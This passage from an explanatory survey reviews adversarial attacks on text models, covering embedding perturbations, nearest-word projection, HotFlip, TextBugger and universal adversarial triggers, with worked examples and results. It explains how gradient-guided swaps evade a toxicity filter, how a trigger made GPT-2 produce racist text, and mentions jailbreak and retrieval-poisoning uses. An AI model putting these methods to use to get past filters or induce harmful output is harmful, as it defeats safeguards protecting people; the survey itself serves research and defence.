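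These figures are consistent with the earlier finding that noise is a weak regulariser. AlpacaEval measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, so a higher score may reflect a change in style or length as well as fewer mistakes. Jain and colleagues also used noise for a different purpose, on models that write whole answers rather than choose between a few labels. Their result does not show whether a worst-case direction would have worked better or worse there.

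Researchers still occasionally use FreeLB itself for classification. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tried it in a competition on logical reasoning. Entrants had to decide whether a conclusion followed from its premises, regardless of whether it was true in the real world. One part of the task also required them to filter out irrelevant premises. The ranking score combined accuracy with a penalty for letting a conclusion's plausibility influence the answer.

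On that part, adding FreeLB raised a system's score from 45.03 to 57.53. Replacing both FreeLB and a simpler consistency term with a KL loss also gave 57.53. This KL loss penalised differences between the model's outputs for a plainly worded argument and a more complicated rewording of it, so it encouraged the same stability as virtual adversarial training, but between two real texts.

The differences in accuracy are smaller than they look. The reported accuracies differ in steps of about 0.53 points, which implies a test set of around 190 arguments. If so, the system without FreeLB misclassified four arguments, and the other two systems misclassified one each. Shaikh and colleagues dropped FreeLB because it needs several passes through the network for every input. They kept the KL loss, moved to a larger model, and classified every argument correctly.

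## Turning a perturbed vector back into a word

A regulariser can work with perturbed embeddings that match no text, but an attacker has to submit actual words. The obvious way to get them is projection onto the nearest token. For an embedding $e$, a perturbation $\delta$ and a vocabulary $V$, it picks

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w \in V} \|e + \delta - e_w\|_2 .$$

### Why the nearest word is usually the original

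In the four-word classifier, the one-step attack moved *good* to (0.91, 0.68), where the prediction flips. That point is 0.20 from *good* and about 0.25 from *decent*, so projection returns *good* and undoes the attack. Projecting the end point of PGD also returns *good*.

This was a near miss. The step happens to point straight at *decent*, which is 0.45 away, so a budget of 0.23 would have taken it past halfway and projection would have returned *decent*. In general, suppose a neighbouring word lies at distance $D$ and the perturbation makes an angle $\theta$ with the direction to it. The perturbed point is closer to the neighbour than to the original only if

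$$\|\delta\|_2 > \frac{D}{2\cos\theta} .$$

A perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest neighbour never changes the word, and one that doesn't point straight at that neighbour must be even longer to have an effect. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the direction to a given neighbour is typically about 1/16, so a random perturbation would need to be about eight times as long as the distance to that neighbour to bring the vector closer to it than to the original word. By then, the vector may well be closest to some unrelated word.

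The perturbation budgets that worked best in training were far too small to turn one word into another. In the movie-review classifier of Miyato and colleagues, an embedding had 256 coordinates with variance 1, so its typical length was 16. Two vectors of that length with the cosine distance between *good* and *bad*, 0.361, are about 13.6 apart. A perturbation aimed straight from one to the other would have to exceed half that distance, 6.8, to change the nearest word, but the budget for the entire review was 5.

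### Matching signs instead of distances

The earliest of these attacks avoided the problem by ignoring distance. Papernot and colleagues computed the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs, for their LSTM classifier. For word $i$ it gives a vector $J_i$ of 128 derivatives, which show how the score of the currently predicted class changes with each coordinate of the embedding $x_i$. The attack replaces the word with

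$$w = \arg\min_{z \in V} \big\| \operatorname{sgn}(x_i - z) - \operatorname{sgn}(J_i) \big\| ,$$

where $z$ runs over the embeddings of the dictionary words. A word matches well if moving to it changes most coordinates in the direction that lowers the score. The attack makes one replacement, checks the prediction, and continues with other words until the prediction changes. The published algorithm gives no rule for choosing which word to replace next.

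In the four-word example, the derivatives of the score at *good* are (2, −4), with signs (+, −). Subtracting *decent* from *good* gives (0.2, −0.4), which has the same signs. Subtracting *bad* gives a matching sign in only one coordinate, and subtracting *table* gives none. The rule therefore picks *decent*, and the attack succeeds where projection failed.

The 2018 survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* describes this step as a search for the closest word embedding, but the formula compares only signs, so a word a hundred times further away in the same direction would match just as well. The match is also likely to be loose. If the signs were random, the best of 10,000 dictionary words would agree with the Jacobian on only about 86 of the 128 coordinates.

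Papernot and colleagues reported an error rate of 100% on 2,000 reviews after changing an average of 9.18 words out of 71.06, or about 13%. The error rate means little by itself, since the attack keeps replacing words, without limit, until the prediction changes. The number of words changed is more informative, but it was measured on the model's training reviews. The model classified all of those correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, so it had overfitted badly, and new reviews might need more or fewer changes. Papernot and colleagues did not compare the attack with a simpler one, such as inserting strongly positive or negative words at random.

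The published example is a negative review that begins "I wouldn't rent this one". The attack replaced *I* with *Excellent*, and the model classified the review as positive. A person would still read the review as negative, so the model is wrong, but the sentence is no longer grammatical. The attack tends to put very positive words into negative reviews, and after nine such changes a reader might not be sure what the reviewer thought. Papernot and colleagues did not test this with readers, and they left grammar to future work.

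### Gradient steps followed by a nearest-word search

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, used plain projection. They perturbed the embeddings with an image attack, either the fast gradient method or DeepFool, and then replaced each one with its nearest word. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary between classes lies and steps towards it. They claimed to produce very high-quality texts that differed from the originals in only a few words, on movie reviews and two sets of Reuters news stories. But they withdrew the paper two days after posting it because it lacked "some crucial details", and said they would resubmit a full version.

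Other researchers still used the method as a baseline. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, compared it with their own attack, which misspells important words or replaces them with similar ones. They attacked three types of classifier, each on short Rotten Tomatoes snippets and on full IMDB reviews. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Classifier | Reviews | Fast gradient sign and nearest word | DeepFool and nearest word | TextBugger |
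|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Snippets | 32.4% | 35.2% | 92.7% |
| Logistic regression | Full | 41.1% | 30.0% | 95.2% |
| Convolutional network | Snippets | 25.7% | 28.5% | 85.1% |
| Convolutional network | Full | 36.2% | 23.9% | 90.5% |
| LSTM | Snippets | 25.0% | 24.4% | 80.2% |
| LSTM | Full | 31.5% | 26.3% | 86.7% |

Altering a random 10% of the words succeeded at most 2.7% of the time, so some of the gradient's information survives projection. The gap between the projection methods and TextBugger is harder to interpret. TextBugger can change a single character to turn a word into one outside the model's vocabulary, which projection cannot do. It also tries five alterations of each word and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most, whereas projection takes the nearest word without checking its effect. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization*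 (2018) similarly describes gradient attacks on embeddings in general as efficient but with a poor success rate.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, argued that the method of Gong and colleagues produces "word-salad" because it replaces every word with its nearest neighbour. That does not fit the results of Li and colleagues, whose fast-gradient version changed only 4.3% to 10.6% of the words. The difference may come from the perturbation budget. With a small budget, most words project back to themselves and the attack often fails. If the budget is large enough to push most words past the halfway point to a neighbour, those words all change at once, including the ones that have no effect on the prediction.

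Xu and colleagues describe a remedy that replaces words one at a time, starting with those that affect the prediction most, and stops as soon as the prediction changes. HotFlip works this way. The procedure limits the number of changes but doesn't guarantee that they make sense. Xu and colleagues tested an attack by Tsai and colleagues (2019) that follows the same procedure, and called its output largely gibberish. In one negative review, the attack turned "hard to deal with" into "tantrumming to marker with".

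### Steering the perturbation towards real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, reversed the order of the steps. They fixed a set of directions that lead to real words, and only then used the gradient to decide how far to move along each. For a word with embedding $e$ and another word $k$, the direction is a vector of length 1,

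$$d_k = \frac{e_k - e}{\|e_k - e\|_2},$$

and the perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$r(\alpha) = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k .$$

The weights come from the same one-step formula that Miyato and colleagues had used for the perturbation itself,

$$\alpha = \epsilon \,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_\alpha L .$$

At zero weights, the chain rule gives $g_k = d_k \cdot \nabla_e L$, so the weight of word $k$ is proportional to how fast the loss rises as the embedding starts to move towards that word. The budget again covers the whole text.

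Computing directions between all pairs of words in a large vocabulary would take a lot of computation. Sato and colleagues therefore used only the ten nearest neighbours of each word, and recomputed them at each training iteration because the embeddings kept changing.

In the four-word classifier, the two nearest neighbours of *good* are *decent* and *bad*. If the method uses only these two, with a budget of 0.2, the weights are 0.18 for *decent* and 0.08 for *bad*. The resulting perturbation, (−0.16, 0.16), moves *good* to (0.84, 0.66), where the score is −0.09 and the prediction flips. The new point is 0.23 from *good* and 0.24 from *decent*, so projection would still return *good*. But *decent* has the larger weight, so the attacker can try it as the replacement.

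The perturbation in this example has a length of 0.23, which exceeds the budget of 0.2 because the budget now limits the weights, and directions that partly agree add up to a longer vector. With ten neighbours, the perturbation of a word can be up to $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long as its vector of weights. Sato and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 15 for their method and 5 for ordinary adversarial training, but these values are not directly comparable because the first limits the weights and the second limits the perturbation itself.

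### Accuracy with restricted directions

Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to lower accuracy somewhat. They mainly wanted to make perturbations interpretable. For comparison, they reimplemented the earlier methods in the same code. The table shows test error rates without the virtual adversarial loss.

| Dataset | No perturbation | Any direction | Towards real words |
|---|---|---|---|
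| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Electronics reviews | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia categories) | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

The last two columns differ by ten reviews out of 25,000 on IMDB. The gap on Rotten Tomatoes is larger, but it amounts to 17 of 1,066 test snippets and could easily be chance. The improvement on RCV1, with nearly 50,000 test texts, is more than four times its standard error. On DBpedia the restricted method did slightly worse than no perturbation. At finding grammatical errors, the restricted and unrestricted methods scored almost the same, 42.26 and 42.28, against a baseline of 39.21.

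The restriction therefore seems to raise the error little or not at all, and may lower it on some datasets. The virtual adversarial loss gave similar results, with an IMDB error of 5.69% for free directions and 5.66% for restricted ones. On Rotten Tomatoes, this loss lowered the error to 14.26% with free directions, whereas Miyato and colleagues had found that it raised the error.

Sato and colleagues suggest that directions towards real words contain useful information, but their control experiments show that the directions aren't enough by themselves. Moving each embedding towards one of its ten nearest neighbours, chosen at random, gave an error of 6.69% on IMDB, hardly better than the 6.74% from random noise. Using only the best direction for each word gave 6.64%. Most of the benefit appeared only when the gradient could combine several directions.

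### Reading a text from the weights

Sato and colleagues rebuilt a text by finding the word with the largest perturbation and replacing it with the neighbour the perturbation pointed towards most strongly. In one negative review, changing *this* to *that* in the phrase "this sorry movie" changed the classifier's output to positive. The change preserves the meaning, so this is a genuine adversarial example, and a much better one than *Excellent wouldn't rent*.

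The grammar model made similar mistakes. It correctly marked *choose* as wrong in a sentence containing "for having choose". After the swap to *choosing*, it found no error, although the correct word is *chosen*.

Unrestricted perturbations were much harder to interpret than restricted ones. Sato and colleagues looked for the word whose direction had the highest cosine similarity with each perturbation. For *practise*, wrongly used in place of *play*, the unrestricted method pointed to the misspelling *UNFORTUNETELY*, while the restricted method pointed to *play*. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey, describes the texts of Gong and colleagues as less readable than those of Sato and colleagues, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

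These were selected examples. Sato and colleagues did not report how often a rebuilt text fooled the model, so their results can't be compared with the success rates in the TextBugger experiments.

### One neighbour per word, and fewer words

The weights in this method can be negative. If the four-word example had included *table* among the neighbours, its weight would have been −0.13, pushing *good* away from *table*. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, objected that an embedding could therefore move away from its neighbours as well as towards them, and that a mixture of several directions has no single interpretation. The method also moved every word in the text at least a little.

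Their alternative, sparse projected gradient descent, starts from the ordinary adversarial perturbation $r_i$ of each word. It finds the neighbour whose direction $u_i^*$ has the highest cosine similarity with $r_i$ and keeps only the component along that direction:

$$\hat r_i = (r_i \cdot u_i^*)\, u_i^* .$$

"Projected" in the method's name refers to this operation, which still produces a vector rather than a token. The method then sets the smaller perturbations to zero. In the main experiment, Barham and Feizi kept the largest quarter of the perturbations, chose among 15 neighbours, and used a step size of 25 instead of 5. The larger step makes sense because projection removes most of its length. If the gradient had no relation to the neighbours, projecting the step onto the best of 15 directions in 256 dimensions would keep only about a tenth of its length.

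On IMDB, the pre-trained classifier had an error rate of 7.31%. Both earlier forms of adversarial training lowered it to 6.42%, and the new method lowered it to 6.46%. These are the best of at least five runs each, and the 0.04-point difference amounts to ten reviews. Sato and colleagues had noticeably worse results with one direction per word, so the new method's larger step or its choice of fewer words may have made up for that restriction. Barham and Feizi did not test those two changes separately.

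They also trained a language model on movie reviews and used its perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, to measure how natural the perturbed sequences were. Perplexity was 117.93 for the original reviews, 122.53 after ordinary perturbation, 123.86 with the method of Sato and colleagues, and 119.02 with the new method. Much of the new method's advantage probably comes from leaving three-quarters of the words unchanged.

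Barham and Feizi concluded that more realistic adversarial examples regularise better. Their comparison of three methods doesn't support this, since the method with the most natural sequences had slightly higher error than the other two. They based the claim partly on finding that changing fewer words gave better accuracy within their method, but that could have other causes.

### The perturbed point still lies between words

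Restricting the directions gives each perturbation a readable label, such as "*good* towards *decent*", and suggests a substitute word to try. The perturbed input still does not correspond to actual text, because the embedding moves only part of the way towards the new word. Barham and Feizi found that, at the best settings for all three methods, the perturbed vectors still tended to lie closer to the original word than to any other, so projecting them onto the nearest word would undo most of the perturbations.

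Replacing a word moves its embedding all the way to the new word's embedding, and the loss can change direction along the way. On the straight line from *good* to *table*, the score rises from 1.00 to 2.13 a third of the way along, then falls to −1.60 at *table*. A method that uses only the slope at the start of the line would give *table* a negative weight and reject it, although the swap changes the prediction. A word with a positive weight can also fail to change the prediction, so an attacker has to run the model on the rebuilt text to find out whether a swap works.

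A nearby word may also have the wrong meaning. In one favourable review, Sato and colleagues' method pointed from *better* to *worse*. They present this as a success, and it does show clearly what would raise the loss, but a model is probably right to change its prediction after that swap. Li and colleagues had the same problem with the common word2vec embeddings, where *better* can be the nearest neighbour of *worst*. They switched to GloVe embeddings and wrote that neighbours there were "guaranteed" to be similar in meaning, but Xu and colleagues point out that GloVe places *cheap* close to *pricey*.

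Gong and colleagues judged their texts with Word Mover's Distance, which has the same weakness. It adds up how far the words of one text must move through the embedding space to become the words of another. Swapping a word for an antonym with a nearby vector therefore counts as a small change, even when it reverses the review's meaning.

One solution is to adjust the embeddings themselves by counter-fitting, which uses a thesaurus to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Xu and colleagues tried counter-fitted embeddings in a different kind of attack, in which a neural network rewrites the whole review. Two annotators judged a small sample of the rewritten reviews, and the share that kept the original sentiment rose from 46% to 64%. The annotators couldn't tell the sentiment of another 28%.

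## Choosing token swaps by gradient

Projection starts from a perturbed vector and looks for a word near it. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead considers only swaps of one real token for another, so every input it tries can be written as text. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would raise the loss, and one gradient gives estimates for all possible swaps.

### A swap as a vector

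Let $x_i$ be the one-hot vector of the token at position $i$, and suppose the token is $a$. Replacing it with $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. The swap is therefore a vector $v$ with −1 in the entry for $a$, +1 in the entry for $b$, and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of this vector with the gradient is a straight-line, or first-order, estimate of the change in loss:

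$$\Delta L \approx \nabla_x L \cdot v = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}} .$$

These derivatives exist because the model multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix, which works even with fractional entries that no real text would have. One forward and one backward pass produce the derivatives for every token at every position. The attack then picks the position and new token with the largest difference.

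The same estimate can be written with embeddings. Since $e_i = E x_i$, the chain rule gives $\partial L / \partial x_i^{(b)} = e_b \cdot g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Therefore

$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i .$$

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) used this version to attack translation models. Computing it for every word and position requires one matrix multiplication, which takes no more computation than the model uses to score the whole vocabulary for its output.

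The formula is still in use. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a model's output so that a second model trained on that output without permission learns less. *CamoDocs* (2026) uses it to write documents that mislead the language models that retrieve them.

### Estimates and true changes in the four-word classifier

The gradient of the loss at *good* is (−0.54, 1.08). The table compares the estimated change in loss for each possible replacement with the true change.

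| Replacement | Distance from *good* | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| decent | 0.45 | +0.54 | +1.50 |
| bad | 1.50 | +0.81 | +1.81 |
| table | 1.51 | −1.72 | +1.47 |

The estimate is much too low for *decent* and *bad*, though it ranks them correctly. For *table* it has the wrong sign, because the loss first falls and then rises between the original word's embedding and that of *table*.

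A straight-line estimate such as HotFlip's grows in proportion to distance, so a word twice as far away in the same direction gets an estimate twice as large. The largest estimates therefore tend to go to distant words, where a straight line is usually least reliable. HotFlip's estimate is higher for *bad* than for *decent*, but Sato and colleagues divided the same dot product by the distance between the words and so gave *decent* more weight.

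The error depends on direction as well as distance. *Bad* is more than three times as far from *good* as *decent* is, but the two errors are nearly equal, at 1.01 and 0.97. The move to *bad* changes only $x$, and the score is linear in $x$. The move to *table* changes $y$ by 1.5, and the score curves in $y$.

Without constraints, the attack would replace *good* with *bad*, which raises the loss most but also changes the correct answer. HotFlip therefore needs extra rules when it swaps whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed it mainly for character-level classifiers, where changing a letter usually leaves the meaning intact.

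### Insertions, deletions and sequences of changes

HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of flips. Inserting *x* before the last letter of *cat* turns the *t* into an *x* and the blank after it into a *t*. If the new character goes in at position $j$ of a word, the estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j^{(a)}} + \sum_{j' > j} \left( \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{j'}^{(b')}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{j'}^{(a')}} \right),$$

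where $a'$ is the character that was at position $j'$ and $b'$ is the one that moves there from the left. A deletion shifts the characters the other way. An operation made of $N$ flips has a vector of length $\sqrt{2N}$, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divided each estimate by that length. Otherwise, operations that move many characters would have an advantage over single flips.

An attack usually needs several changes, and the gradient is different after each one. HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising sequences of changes at every step. It applies each sequence to the text, computes a new gradient there, and adds the estimate for the next change. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the texts after one and two changes to the original text $x_0$, the score of three changes is

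$$\text{score}(c_1, c_2, c_3) = \frac{\partial L(x_0)}{\partial c_1} + \frac{\partial L(x_1)}{\partial c_2} + \frac{\partial L(x_2)}{\partial c_3} .$$

For up to $r$ changes with a beam of width $b$, HotFlip's search takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every change exactly would take a forward pass for each of the $|V|$ characters at each of the $L$ positions, or about $brL|V|$ passes in total. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and 20 changes, exact testing would take about 2.8 million forward passes, while HotFlip takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes.

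### News stories with altered letters

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG News, which contains news stories in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Their classifier built a representation of each word from its characters and passed these representations to an LSTM. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change up to 10% of a story's characters. It could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, because that would be more likely to change the meaning.

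In an evaluation on a tenth of the test set, HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of stories, even when the classifier had to choose a wrong category with at least 0.9 confidence. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. About 80% of its operations were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. A greedy search, which keeps only one sequence, did worse, especially at high confidence. An attack that tried random character changes and used only the classifier's outputs was much weaker than HotFlip.

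The classifier labeled a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday as world news with 57% confidence. Changing one letter in the story, so that *mood* became *mooP*, made the classifier label it as science and technology with 95% confidence.

Changing one letter may matter so much because it can move a word's representation close to those of different words. A classifier that reads whole words gives every unknown word the same embedding, but a character-based one computes a separate representation for any string. After *local* became *loral*, the nearest words to its representation were *moral*, *Moral*, *coral* and *morals*, and *local* was not among the closest five.

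The alterations affected people much less than the classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues showed crowd workers 600 stories, half of them altered so that the classifier got them wrong. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is good evidence that the alterations preserved the stories' topics, although readers can often identify a topic without understanding every detail.

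The attack is also fast enough to generate altered texts during training, and Ebrahimi and colleagues compared this with training on perturbed embeddings.

### Whole words need stricter rules

Ebrahimi and colleagues used whole-word swaps to attack a convolutional network that classified movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. They allowed a swap only if the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the words were the same part of speech. They also did not replace very common words such as *the*, or swap a word for another form of itself.

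In the four-word classifier, the similarity rule alone would leave only *decent* as a replacement for *good*. The cosine similarity of *good* is 0.93 with *decent*, 0.40 with *table* and −0.32 with *bad*. Replacing *good* with *decent* gives a genuine adversarial example.

Under these rules, Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 successful attacks on the real reviews, each changing one or two words. That was 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had got right. Some of the examples are convincing, such as a scathing review that called *Enigma* a good name for such an obtuse film. Replacing *good* with *terrific* made the classifier label the review positive. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples are too rare to be much of a threat to word-level models.

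That conclusion depends on the rules and on the limit of one or two changes. TextBugger, which could also misspell words, succeeded on 80% to 95% of the reviews in the experiments described earlier. The 2% figure reflects how much a strict similarity rule limits an attack, and it isn't evidence that word-level classifiers are robust.

Michel and colleagues compared attacks on translation models under different constraints. One version could replace a word with any other. A second could use only the original word's ten nearest neighbours, which they expected to be closer in meaning and to make the first-order estimate more accurate. A third swapped letters within a word to produce a misspelling outside the vocabulary. They measured damage with chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters, which agreed better with human judgements than two more common measures did.

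| Allowed replacements | Relative fall in translation score | Similarity of altered sentence to original |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 25.6% | 74.3 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 15.2% | 77.6 |
| Swapped letters | 23.6% | 86.6 |

These results are for an LSTM that translated from French to English. Restricting the attack to neighbours reduced the damage by about 40% and preserved only slightly more of the sentence. Swapping letters did nearly as much damage as unrestricted word substitutions and kept the sentence far more similar to the original, although chrF gives misspellings high similarity scores because most of the letters stay the same. Neighbours could still be poor substitutes. For example, in the French for "Why do this?", the attack replaced *why* with a verb meaning *interrogate*.

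### Checking the estimate with forward passes

HotFlip relies on estimates throughout its search. Gil, Chai and colleagues pointed out in *White-to-Black* (2019) that an estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct". Their version, HotFlip+, uses gradients to discard unpromising flips, then runs the model on the rest to measure their true effect. They tested it on a classifier that detected toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions. The table gives the average number of character flips needed to change the prediction.

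| Search | All comments | Excluding the hardest 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+, beam of 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 |

The hardest comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities, so an attack had to change many words. A wider beam helped a lot with those comments but hardly at all with the rest, while checking the true effect of swaps helped with both. These checks required extra forward passes, which made HotFlip+ take about 2.8 times as long per comment as HotFlip with a beam of 10.

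Gil and colleagues also found a way to attack a model without access to its gradients. They trained a second network to imitate the flips HotFlip chose on their own classifier, then used that network to alter 136 toxic comments. After an average of five flips per comment, 42% of them no longer received a toxic rating from Perspective, Google's service for rating toxicity. In a separate check, annotators judged 87.6% of altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

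Later methods mostly did the same, making a shortlist by gradient and then choosing from it by true loss. This corrects errors in the estimates for shortlisted tokens, but it can't recover a good token that never reached the shortlist. In the four-word classifier, a shortlist of two would contain *decent* and *bad*, so the attacker would never learn that *table* also changes the prediction.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the shortlist works in a modern language model, Gemma 2 2B. They were looking for texts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of the model, and used the estimate as in greedy coordinate gradient, a later jailbreak attack. They drew candidate swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which ones improved the result. A token near the top of the shortlist was hardly more likely to help than one near the bottom,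 but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement because they occasionally contained an exceptionally good swap.

Cardoso and colleagues also drew candidates from the model's predictions of likely words, without using the gradient. Many of the swaps that helped had poor gradient ranks. Those with the worst ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient estimate seems to undervalue systematically. The gradient is therefore noisy but still worth using if something else checks its candidates.

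### One phrase for many inputs

HotFlip searches for a new set of changes for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a single phrase, or trigger, that would cause a chosen prediction when added to any input. For a trigger $t$, a target label $\tilde y$ and inputs $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the objective is

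$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \big[ L(\tilde y, f(t; x)) \big],$$

where $f(t; x)$ is the model's output when the trigger comes before the input. The loss now measures distance from the attacker's target, so the attack lowers it instead of raising it. An attacker needs gradients only while searching. Once the phrase exists, anyone can paste it in front of a text.

The constraints also differ. HotFlip has to keep the altered text close to the original, but a trigger doesn't change the original words and can be any nonsense within a length limit.

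The search starts from a neutral phrase such as "the the the". It adds the phrase to a batch of inputs and averages the gradient over the batch, and for each position it ranks the vocabulary by

$$(e_w - e_{t_i}) \cdot \bar g_i ,$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the averaged gradient at the trigger's $i$th token. The lowest values are best. The search then runs the model on the top $k$ tokens and keeps those with the lowest true loss on the batch, moving through the phrase from left to right. Wallace and colleagues used between 20 and 100 candidates per position, and found that considering several instead of one greatly improved the triggers. They also tried a small gradient step followed by projection onto the nearest word, which converged more slowly.

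"Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP" excluded sentiment words from its triggers for movie reviews, because adding *amazing* to a negative review would be a trivial attack. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive SST reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten words on positive reviews.

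*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a student project, repeated the experiment with two useful comparisons. One drew random words and kept those with the lowest true loss, and the other used projection. The project allowed sentiment words, which led to triggers such as "sucks lifeless lifeless", so its figures aren't comparable with the original ones.

| Search | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
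|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% |
| Projection | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Random words, chosen by true loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Gradient shortlist, chosen by true loss | 8.6% | 9.3% |

Projection was clearly the weakest search. On positive reviews, the gap between random words and the gradient shortlist was about 12 reviews out of 444, which could be chance, but on negative reviews the shortlist had a real advantage. Much of the attack's strength in this easy setting came from checking candidates with forward passes.

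### Triggers that expose the training data

Wallace and colleagues also attacked models trained on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model decides whether the second sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the hypothesis did follow, adding the word *nobody* to the front of it reduced the accuracy of three models from about 90% to between 0.03% and 0.50%. The search did not use the third model's gradients, but that model's accuracy still fell from 90.88% to 0.50%. One model classified 99.43% of the altered pairs as contradictions.

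*Nobody* works because of how people wrote the dataset. Among all the words in SNLI hypotheses, it has the strongest statistical association with the contradiction label. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\, p(y)},$$

which is high when word $w$ and label $y$ occur together more often than chance would predict. Simply taking words with high scores also made effective triggers. *No*, *tv* and *naked* reduced one model's accuracy on the same pairs to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%, so an attacker could have broken this model by counting words, with no gradients at all. A hypothesis that starts with *nobody* may also read as a denial, so some of these predictions are less clearly wrong than the misclassified news stories.

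The triggers were much weaker against contradictions, where the best ones lowered accuracy by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspected that models predict "follows" when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't add words that match each pair.

Reading comprehension was harder to attack because the model has to select a particular phrase. On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question and placed it inside a trigger at the start of the passage. They optimised the words around the answer and counted an attack as successful only if the model returned exactly that answer. The table shows results for BiDAF, the model they used in the search.

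| Question type | Questions | False answer alone | Full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 16.9% | 46.7% |

The words around the false answer therefore matter a good deal, and they also work with other answers. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" in the same trigger raised its success rate from 46.7% to 49.2%. Triggers built from words that often occur near correct answers did only slightly better than the false answer alone, so word associations explain less here than on SNLI.

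The models seem to select a phrase of the right type. When Wallace and colleagues reduced each question to its question word, such as *who*, the triggers succeeded on 100% of the who, when and where questions and 96% of the why questions.

Some triggers transferred to other reading models, but unevenly. The trigger for *who* questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on BiDAF and 4.2% on a version with different embeddings. The trigger for *why* questions did better on that second model than on BiDAF, succeeding 49.7% of the time, and deleting some of its tokens raised this to 72.9%. This is probably the source of the 72% that the paper's abstract gives for *why* questions. Shortening the trigger involved querying the second model, so that figure overstates how well the original transferred.

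### From a wrong label to offensive text

The same search also worked on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A model that writes freely has no single wrong label to target, so Wallace and colleagues targeted a type of content. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for a trigger that would make GPT-2 assign high probability to those statements. Leaving user inputs out of the search made the task much simpler and gave similar results.

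GPT-2's tokens can be pieces of words, so after a swap, the trigger's text may split into different tokens from the ones the search selected. Wallace and colleagues converted the trigger back into text after every swap and tokenized it again. This rarely affected the search when triggers had only a few tokens.

A gradient search found a nonsensical six-token trigger for the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Of 100 texts generated from the trigger alone, 63% were judged to contain an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger gave 58% on the version with 345 million parameters, which the search had not used. The trigger includes a word for an ethnic group, but that word alone produced explicit racism in only 2% of samples.

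Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. The four categories in their breakdown for the smaller model also add up to 110%, so at least one figure is wrong, but the overall effect is too large for that to matter much. The percentages come from texts with no user input, so they don't measure how reliably the trigger works when placed before user input. The paper gives only selected examples of that use.

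### AutoPrompt uses the search to elicit knowledge

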